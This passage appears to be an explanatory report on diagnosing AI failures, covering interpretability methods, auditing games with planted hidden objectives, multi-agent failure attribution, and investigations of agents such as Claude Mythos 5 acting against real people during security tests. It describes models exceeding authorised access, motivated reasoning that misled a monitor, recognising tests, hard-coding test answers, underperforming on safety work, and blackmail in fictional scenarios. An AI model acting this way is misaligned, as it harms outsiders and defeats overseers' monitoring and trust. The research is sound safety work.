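Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron whose activity makes the system write *el*. The neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". If it stands for "doctor", the system is choosing the gender from the profession, which is the bias they were worried about. If it stands for "male", its role in choosing *el* is no evidence of bias. The training data can't settle the matter, because the two readings differ only on sentences that the data don't contain:

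| Sentence | Neuron stands for "doctor" | Neuron stands for "male" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor is a man | Active | Active |
| The doctor is a woman | Active | Inactive |
| The nurse is a man | Inactive | Active |

Repeating the experiment on ordinary sentences would support both readings every time, so reproducibility in the usual sense can't help choose between them. Lee and colleagues also want an interpretation to hold on unfamiliar inputs, and they acknowledge that only the readings' different predictions about such inputs can settle which is right. In this example, what they credit to reproducibility comes mostly from testing predictions.

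Reproducibility in the usual sense matters too, and SAEs often lack it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of SAEs trained on different amounts of data from the same model. In one comparison, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens closely matched only 2% of the features of one trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%. Yet the SAEs trained on less data rebuilt activations nearly as well as the one trained on the most. The paper also cites work by Gerasimov and others suggesting that features that change between training runs contain little useful information, and that different runs may divide up the same information differently. A conclusion drawn from a single feature is therefore riskier than one drawn from a group of related features.

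A predictive interpretation anticipates faults that nobody has yet seen. In a hypothetical example from Lee and colleagues, no one has noticed gender bias in translation. Researchers find that a model's representations of professions and gender are entangled, predict that it will mistranslate sentences about female doctors, and write a test to check. Anthropic's investigation of replies in the wrong language came close to a real example. Researchers used NLA explanations to predict a particular kind of faulty training data, which they then found.

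The strength of the argument depends on the evaluation's purpose. Interpretation may help someone think of testing the sentence about a female doctor, but they can then judge the translation from the output alone, without examining the neuron. The argument is stronger when the objective concerns how a decision is made. For example, some regulations prohibit the use of protected characteristics in certain decisions, and a lender's model could break such a rule even if each decision looked reasonable. Evidence that the model used an applicant's sex would then be evidence that it had failed to meet its objective.

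For now, Lee and colleagues' claim is mostly about what interpretation could become. They rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. SAEs fail on reproducibility, and models built around chosen concepts fail on prediction. Probes come closest, clearly passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two. Attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to each word, fail on all three. These ratings are the researchers' judgements and don't come from a common experiment.

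### Several explanations can pass the same test

More than one explanation may pass even a demanding causal test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) taught logical rules to networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be checked. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

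A program could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another program could check whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then answer yes if either check succeeds. The two programs always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so an engineer who wanted to alter one step would need to know which program a network was running.

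The standard way to test whether a program correctly explains a network's computation is an interchange test. Researchers choose neurons that might represent an intermediate step of the program, replace their activations with those from another input, and make the corresponding change in the program. If the network and the program still agree after every swap, the program gets a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate programs for XOR on the same network and found that both got perfect scores, each at several locations in the network.

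They then worked in the other direction, looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found many that did so perfectly, and more than one valid interpretation of each.

These networks are far smaller than a language model, and nobody can check every candidate explanation in a large network. Still, the result shows that a perfect score on this test doesn't prove that an explanation is the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues discuss imposing stricter criteria, requiring several kinds of evidence, or accepting any explanation that lets researchers predict and change the behaviour. The last option is reasonable for engineers repairing a refund assistant, as long as the competing explanations imply the same repair. If they imply different repairs, the engineers can try both, which also tests the explanations further.

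### Do sparse autoencoders find real features?

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well it rebuilds activations, but a good score doesn't mean it has found the features the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial activations whose features they knew. They generated 3,200 features, each a random pattern across 100 numbers, and built each activation from about 20 of them. To imitate real language, they varied how often each feature appeared, from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000.

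All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in these activations, similar to Anthropic's NLAs. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones. Rare features have little effect on the average error, so training does little to favour them, but they may be the ones that matter in safety work.

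The researchers then turned to two real language models, whose true features nobody knows. They compared normal SAEs with versions in which they had fixed part of the network at random values or kept it close to them. The partly random versions did almost as well on the usual measures:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How easy the features are to interpret | 0.90 | 0.87 |
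| Detecting a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs did learn something. In one version, training could move each feature's pattern away from its random starting point until the cosine similarity between the two, a measure of how closely two directions agree, fell to 0.8. At that limit, 36% of the pattern's squared length comes from training. The comparison therefore shows that these scores can't be used to distinguish an SAE that has found the model's features from one that mostly hasn't, not that trained features are meaningless. Anyone who relies on a feature for a diagnosis needs other evidence.

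### Planting a cause and looking for it

Investigators often can't check whether they have explained a real fault correctly. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they train a model to have a particular fault and ask people who don't know about it to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, the system that grades outputs during training. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious research paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

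*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success in earlier versions of the game relied heavily on access to the model's training data. AI agents that later replaced the human teams succeeded when the SAE's training data included the invented documents and failed when it didn't. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. In a different game, some models deliberately did badly on tests, and teams that could only send prompts and read the replies couldn't identify which ones.

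Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs by repeating the original game with agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to explain what caused the model's odd habits. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on general text didn't help, because they had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

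This is a real improvement, though the agents with NLAs still failed about six times out of seven. Some of the researchers' choices may also have helped these agents. They trained the NLA on general text, but it began as a copy of the model under investigation, which had already been trained on the invented documents. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text with no mention of reward models, and investigators of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. That was probably fair, since such evidence got too little credit under the old rules, but it favoured agents with an NLA.

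Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly looked there.

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general. AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

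With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the target model's internals. It used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. A related tool made the target write the user's messages instead of its own. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and the messages it wrote revealed this because they came from invented users who said they worked there.

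Tools that read or altered activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average with the easiest models, but slightly lowered it with models trained more robustly against confessing. One tool, which steered models towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued those faults.

The agent also did not always understand the evidence a tool gave it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to programming-competition formats, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

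### Planted causes and natural ones

AuditBench mainly tests whether an agent can find a hidden behaviour, which is easier than explaining one. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an agent would accuse a harmless model. Anthropic included harmless models in a 2026 test in which a human auditor, working with an AI agent, had to identify saboteurs. The auditor put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models. That is encouraging, but the saboteurs didn't try to hide, and someone who picked three of the five models at random would be right one time in ten.

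A planted cause is probably easier to find than most natural ones. Researchers usually add it through brief training with a narrow purpose, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A natural fault may develop gradually from many sources. Success also depends heavily on how the cause is planted. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which type natural faults resemble more.

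Some natural causes do look like planted ones. OpenAI's goblins came partly from one faulty reward, and Anthropic's wrong-language replies from one kind of faulty data. But investigators managed to explain these faults, and they are most likely to explain faults with a single clear cause. Planted causes are therefore better for comparing tools than for estimating how often an investigation of a real model would succeed.

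### Judging methods by their usefulness

In response to such disappointing results, the Google DeepMind team judges interpretability methods by how well they perform a concrete task. It recommends choosing a long-term goal, finding a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and trying simple methods first. It advises researchers to develop something more complicated only if prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's reasoning all fail.

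The team draws partly on its own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It spent much of 2024 measuring how well SAEs rebuilt activations with few active features, and later concluded that it had learned little from those scores. It learned more by testing the prediction that a classifier built on interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data. Mostly it didn't, and SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but gave them a lower priority.

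*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example of success from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. Researchers suspected that the model recognised the tests. When they subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. A direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked better than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Nanda uses the case to argue that incomplete understanding can be enough. His team also warns that researchers have to rule out side effects, since subtracting the direction might cause misbehaviour for some other reason.

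Usefulness is a good way to choose between methods, but it doesn't verify any one explanation. An NLA that helps agents win more auditing games may still be wrong about a particular refund, and a steering direction may be useful even if researchers have misunderstood what it represents. The team partly addresses this by allowing the task to be a prediction, such as finding the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving its user. An explanation is useful for such a task only if it identifies the cause accurately enough to predict what will happen.

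A task can also become a poor guide once researchers concentrate on it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the team's post argues that asking researchers to name a practical benefit in advance steers them away from important discoveries. The commenter points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements. Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic approach as one of six directions for the field, alongside the more ambitious aim of understanding models completely. The disagreement is mainly about which research to pursue. Even a discovery made out of curiosity has to predict something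 before an engineer can rely on it, and the DeepMind team asks for such a check at the end of its own exploratory projects.

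## Investigating a single failure or incident

Engineers investigating a single serious failure have only one run to explain and can't risk waiting for another failure, whereas they can test an explanation of wrongful refusals on hundreds of new requests.

Suppose the retailer has replaced its assistant with four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. One plans the work, one looks up orders, one checks the plan against company policy, and one makes payments. A customer who returns one pair of shoes from an order of three receives £240 instead of £80. The retailer's engineers could investigate as follows:

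1. They preserve the trace, along with the versions of the models, prompts and tools, before an update or routine deletion destroys them.
2. They rebuild the sequence of events from the actions and tool results, and only then read the agents' written reasoning, which may be wrong.
3. They look for the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right payment.
4. They rerun the agents from that step with one factor altered and everything else the same.
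5. They search other traces for the same fault.

In this case the lookup agent reported "amount: £240" at step 3, and the planner proposed a refund of £240 at step 4. The checking agent approved the refund at step 6 because it didn't exceed the order total, and the payment agent paid it at step 7.

### The decisive step

Correcting step 3, 4 or 6 would have prevented the overpayment. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, a 2025 paper by Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and others, gives a rule for choosing between such steps. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ(i,t) be the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t, with all earlier steps unchanged. The corrections that would have rescued a failed run are:

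C(τ) = {(i, t) : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0}

The decisive step is the earliest step in C(τ). For the overpayment, this is step 3, and the lookup agent is responsible.

The decisive step may not be the root cause. Perhaps the lookup agent mistook the order total for the price of one pair because the order database stores the total in a field called "amount". Engineers can rename the field, which would protect later customers.

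A rerun may also succeed by chance without any correction, so engineers have to rerun both versions several times. If the uncorrected version fails in 12 of 20 reruns from step 3 and the corrected version fails in 1 of 20, the correction lowers the failure rate from 60% to 5%. A single successful rerun of the corrected version would have been weak evidence, because the uncorrected version also succeeds 40% of the time.

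### Why long runs are harder to investigate

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one transcript contains more than 2,000 actions. Rerunning a corrected version of every action in that transcript 20 times would take over 40,000 reruns, many of them hours long.

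Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, warn that when a system plans in many stages, a small early mistake can grow and affect every task that depends on it. They add that most methods for explaining models were developed for single predictions. By the time a run visibly fails, the mistake may be hundreds of steps back, and each step since may have been a sensible response to the one before.

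Sometimes no single step is decisive. If a customer wasn't due a refund and two agents each paid one, correcting either payment alone would still leave a wrongful refund, so C(τ) is empty. Engineers would have to correct combinations of steps, and a run of 2,000 steps has about two million pairs.

Long runs create a further problem because they outgrow the amount of text a model can process at once. The software then replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction, and the agent continues from there. An early guess can appear in the summary as a fact. In one of the runs, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in almost none of its answers after the first compaction, and in about 40% after the second.

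The effect of a correction may also weaken within a few turns. Anthropic's researchers replayed harmful moments from Claude Mythos 5's run after inserting a reminder of which systems the task covered. When the reminder came right before the model's next turn, the model stopped in 90% of replays. With three turns in between, it stopped in 40%, and without a reminder it never stopped. An investigator who inserted the reminder slightly too early could wrongly conclude that it made little difference.

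### How well software can find the decisive step

Reading thousands of actions takes a long time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Zhang, Yin and their co-authors built a benchmark called Who&When from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems, in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

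Giving a model the whole log at once worked better for identifying the agent responsible for the failure, while having it go through the log one step at a time worked better for finding the step where the mistake occurred. This makes sense because the whole log shows what each agent was supposed to contribute, but a small mistake is easy to miss when reading everything at once.

A later 2025 method, *Abduct, Act, Predict*, has the model infer why a step went wrong, propose a correction and predict whether the run would then have succeeded. It chose the same step as people who had read the logs in 47.5% of logs from automatically built systems, compared with 16.7% for a baseline method. On logs from systems designed by people, which are more complex, it reached 29.3%, compared with 12.1%. Newer models may well do better, but even a high score wouldn't prove that correcting the chosen step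 would have saved the run, so engineers would still have to rerun it with the correction.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and others, instead classifies failures by type. Its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types in three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The retailer's overpayment involved inadequate checking, because the third agent compared the refund with the wrong figure. An investigator couldn't find the misnamed database field from that label alone. The label would be more useful after 50 investigations, when the retailer could count how many failures a better checking agent might have caught.

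### Unsanctioned actions in a test by AISI

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a security exercise in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed every run with automated scans and expert reading and found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise.

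| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 targeted a real open-source project and its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

In this test, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. The public couldn't have used the models in this form, so the rate of 9 runs in 43 (21%) can't be applied to everyday use. The rate is imprecise even for this test, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 35%. That interval is probably too narrow because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found material that an earlier one had left behind.

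AISI identified several contributing causes. The task was hard, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. It may still have made misbehaviour more likely, and rerunning the task with a corrected prompt could test this.

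### Replaying the incident

AISI's first account did not establish whether Mythos 5 understood that it was acting against real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this for the most serious run in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In that run, the model called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had reasonably mistaken real people for characters, better information should have stopped it.

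The researchers started from the summary the model would have continued from just before a key action. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones, then added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another model made up the results of its tool calls so that nothing it did could reach the real internet. They tested nine different numbers of added statements, from zero to 16, and ran 25 replays for each, or 225 replays per model.

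In separate trials, the researchers started from the same edited summaries but asked the model about its situation instead of letting it continue. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its behaviour didn't change to match its answers, and it still continued in every replay with all 16 statements added.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. It continued in 3 of 25 replays, which they found concerning. The other 22 also help explain the cause, because they show that Mythos 5 responded much more to a prohibition than to facts from which it should have inferred one.

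Other models showed the same gap between answers and behaviour. Six of the seven in the main comparison, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued in circumstances where they said that continuing would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. However, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all of them Anthropic's.

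The replays have two weaknesses as evidence about causes. Every model started from a summary of Mythos 5's run, with an attack already under way, so a model that continued the attack might never have begun one itself. The researchers also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, so the figures aren't rates of completed attacks.

### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the maintainer was real, and examined the reasons the models gave. They considered 15 kinds of reason clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 gave more of these, on average, than any other model in the comparison.

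In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file doesn't help to show whether the maintainer was part of the exercise or an outsider. In 17% of answers, the model argued that the target couldn't be an outsider because a proper exercise would never let it attack one. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which is what the model needed to show. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although the year was 2026.

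The researchers describe this as "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to reach a conclusion influences how someone weighs the evidence. They argue that less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. They also note that every invalid reason favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. I find this second argument weaker, because the maintainer was real. A model that reached the right conclusion had good evidence for it and no need for bad arguments.

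An experiment on a different Mythos 5 incident avoids this difficulty. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, without any context, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted its evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise such evidence, so something about the context had changed how it read the results.

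Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. An Anthropic monitor that read the whole transcript flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving the actions and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%. An investigator who reads the reasoning first risks making the same mistake.

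### What Anthropic's investigations add

Anthropic made this mistake in July, when it described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly said that the internet it could reach was simulated. It withdrew that account in September, acknowledging that it shouldn't have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's statements alone. By then, its researchers had replayed the transcripts, changing one factor at a time, and found that similar incidents had different causes.

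| Model in the incident | What researchers changed | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Continued about as often as before |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the system was real | Never continued by the original route |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | Acted against the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
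| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Acted against the target in 23% |
| Internal research model | Offered a way to abandon the task without penalty | Always gave up within four turns of finding that its assigned target had gone |

Opus 4.7 had identified the company as real but assumed it had permission, so its behavior changed with evidence about permission but not with evidence that the company was real. Mythos 5 often acknowledged the signs that the internet was real. Adding those signs at one point in the transcript raised the share of replays in which it said the internet was real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. The test environment had automatically shut down the internal research model's target machine, and the model had no way to abandon the task. A retailer would create similar conditions by giving its agents an order they couldn't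 process and no way to hand it to a person.

The researchers also used natural language autoencoders to look for unexpressed doubts in Mythos 5. In 44 of 234 actions where it called its environment simulated, the explanations of its activations contained signs that the environment was real. These tools often produce false statements, so Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence. The replays are better evidence because the researchers controlled what changed, although simulated tool results never perfectly match real ones.

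Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning but found no single root cause. Milder forms of the behaviour appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding it. One probable contributor was that the final version of Mythos 5 trained without a set of tasks that rewarded models for accepting failure when a task was impossible. Anthropic had left those tasks out partly because it suspected they made models lazy.

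### Did newer models improve, or did they recognise the test?

To find out whether the behaviour was limited to one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs. Among newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% of its runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so the 32% figure is hard to interpret.

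In October 2026 Anthropic published a separate assessment of the AISI incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. Both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic emphasises better training. AISI's researchers can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that their conduct was being tested, though they don't claim that training made no difference.

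AISI's doubt comes from the models' reasoning. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Suspecting such a test could make a model behave better, but recognising a simulation can have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's own simulations of a security exercise, newer models acted harmfully only after saying that the environment was fake. Greater awareness could therefore raise or lower the measured rate, depending on what the model thinks it has recognised.

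Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which it took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training one copy with more of the tasks that teach appropriate limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the half-trained model averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning, the final Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy with extra tasks about 2.8. Training can therefore change the score. But the score comes from simulated scenarios, some of which probably resemble the extra tasks, so the copy may partly have learned to recognise them.

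Replays of real transcripts provide some independent support. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to a harmful plan, it held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in 100%. These transcripts came from the real internet, so the newer models can't have been reacting to a badly simulated one, though they may still have recognised the exercise as a test. The improvement wasn't uniform, since Opus 5 almost never held back in replays of the internal research model's transcript.

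Both explanations may be partly right. Researchers could test them by suppressing the newer models' recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and rerunning the scenarios. If the rate of attacks stayed near zero, that would favour training as the explanation.

### Searching for similar cases

Investigating one run can't show how common a problem is. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

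Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from security tests, other evaluations and training. Having Claude read them all closely would have been very expensive, so the search had two stages. The first flagged transcripts with simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2%. In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

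Finding all four known incidents is a useful check on the method, but with so small a sample, the Wilson interval still includes a detection rate of only about half. New incidents may also be harder to find than ones investigators already understand.

The incident rate also depends on which runs are counted. The four incidents occurred in seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched. In most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to attack anyone, so the figure mainly reflects how widely Anthropic searched. AISI's rate of 9 runs in 43 comes from a single difficult exercise with open internet access. To estimate the risk in a particular setting, an investigator would have to count only runs in which the model had a comparable opportunity.

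### A measured effect without a known cause

Investigators can detect some failures only by comparing many runs. Suppose an AI company suspects its coding agent does worse work on safety research without saying so. Any one poor result could be an ordinary failure on a hard task, so someone reading a single trace would have little reason to flag it.

To measure the effect, the company's engineers could write 1,000 coding tasks and give each one to the agent twice, once described as safety research and once as research on improving a model's capabilities. If the agent completed 60% of the tasks with the first description and 70% with the second, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Since only the description changed, this would be good evidence that it affected the agent's work.

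It wouldn't show what in the description mattered or why the agent had come to respond to it. The agent's written reasoning might express ethical doubts about some of the safety tasks, but those doubts might not be what caused the poor work. To test this, the engineers could compare the agent's work on safety tasks that raise such doubts with its work on equally difficult safety tasks that don't. If the agent underperformed on both, its doubts about individual tasks would be an unlikely explanation. The engineers could also test copies of the model saved at different stages of training to find out when the gap appeared. That would narrow the search for a cause but wouldn't identify it.

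## Turning findings into fixes

A company that finds its coding agent doing worse work on safety research can act before it knows why. It can give that research to another model the same day and keep looking for the cause. Containing the harm is usually the first decision in a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. Contain the harm, for example by withdrawing a feature or sending the affected cases to people.
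2. Choose the level at which to act.
3. Make the change, preferably without changing anything else.
4. Test what the diagnosis predicts.
5. Add the failure to a regression suite, a collection of past failures that engineers rerun before every later change.
6. Release the new version gradually.
7. Measure again, using the same definition of success.

### Choosing the level

The retailer could act at several levels, depending on what its engineers have found.

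| Level | Possible change | Time needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Delete a sentence that urges caution with refunds | Hours | Replies to other requests change too |
| Tool | Rename the misleading "amount" field in the order database | Days | Other software relies on the old name |
| Data | Refresh the policy pages and log their age | Days | The refresh fails again unnoticed |
| Training | Ask the supplier to retrain the model | Weeks or months | Unrelated behaviour changes |
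| Product rule | Have a person approve refunds over £100 | Hours | Staff get more work and customers wait longer |

A fix at the wrong level may remove the symptom but leave the cause in place. An instruction to answer in English might have stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from replying in Russian, but the mismatched training data could still have affected the next model.

Sometimes a fix at the wrong level doesn't remove the symptom. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, users complained that it felt less intelligent. The company first made the setting easier to find by adding notices at startup and a selector in the interface. Most users still kept the medium default, so Anthropic changed the default back on 7 April.

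### Two remedies for one fall

The retailer's success rate fell from 91% to 83%, partly because requests got harder and partly because the system handled hard requests worse. Suppose replays show that the cautious sentence in the May prompt caused the worse handling. Deleting it should raise the success rate on hard requests from 65% to 75%. With June's customers, the overall rate would then be 87%, and a manager who expected 91% might wrongly conclude that the fix had failed.

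To reach 91% while 40% of requests are hard, the assistant would have to resolve 85% of the hard ones, ten percentage points more than it did in March. Restoring the old prompt can't achieve that. The retailer could build better tools for handling disputes or pass more of them to staff, although the metric counts a handover as a failure. It could also find out why customers have more disputes. If a new courier is losing parcels, changing couriers may help more than any change to the assistant.

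If the diagnosis is right, removing the sentence should improve results on refund disputes and leave parcel tracking at 95%. If the retailer splits its 2,000 daily requests evenly between the two prompts, each prompt gets about 400 hard requests a day. One day of requests therefore gives a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 75%, though the staff must wait another week for repeat contacts.

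### When a fix works for another reason

Suppose the retailer deletes the sentence and switches to a more capable model on the same day, and the success rate on hard requests rises to 78%. Customers benefit, but the new model might have handled disputes better even with the sentence in place.

A successful fix supports a diagnosis only to the extent that the fix would have failed if the diagnosis were wrong. Suppose the engineers give their diagnosis a 50% chance of being right. Deleting one sentence might have a 90% chance of working if they are right and 10% if they are wrong, so success raises their confidence to 90%. Switching models might also have a 90% chance of working if they are right, but 70% if they are wrong, so success raises their confidence only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or 56%.

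Training is an especially broad kind of change. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes attempts to stop models from blackmailing people, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes in tests that used fictional scenarios. Researchers first trained a model on good responses to scenarios that closely resembled the tests, but its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the responses to include reasoning about values and ethics and trained on those instead, the rate fell to 3%.

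Training on a much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, produced the same improvement. These examples looked little like the tests, and the model trained on them also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. Those results are better evidence of a general improvement than a low score on scenarios similar to the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

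The success of the fixes doesn't show where the blackmail came from. The model might have learned the tendency from its original training text and kept it through later training, or later training might have rewarded it by accident. Extra training could reduce blackmail in either case. To find out which, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its later training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off, and the company concluded that the tendency mostly came from the original text. But the run focused on alignment data, so it is weak evidence about whether other parts of later training rewarded blackmail.

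Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Developers could then change the pressure responsible instead of training against its symptoms.

### Keeping old failures fixed

The regression suite's entry for the retailer's mistaken £240 refund would contain the customer's request, the order records and the correct payment of £80. It should also include variations, such as a customer who returns two pairs from an order of five, because a fix might work only for the original order.

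One successful run is weak evidence that a fix worked. A fault that still occurs in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of not appearing in five runs. Failures can also appear when nothing has changed: if a test suite has 200 cases and each passes 98% of the time, about four will fail in every round. Engineers therefore need to compare pass rates over repeated runs. They also shouldn't treat the suite's overall score as an estimate of live performance, because they chose its cases from past failures.

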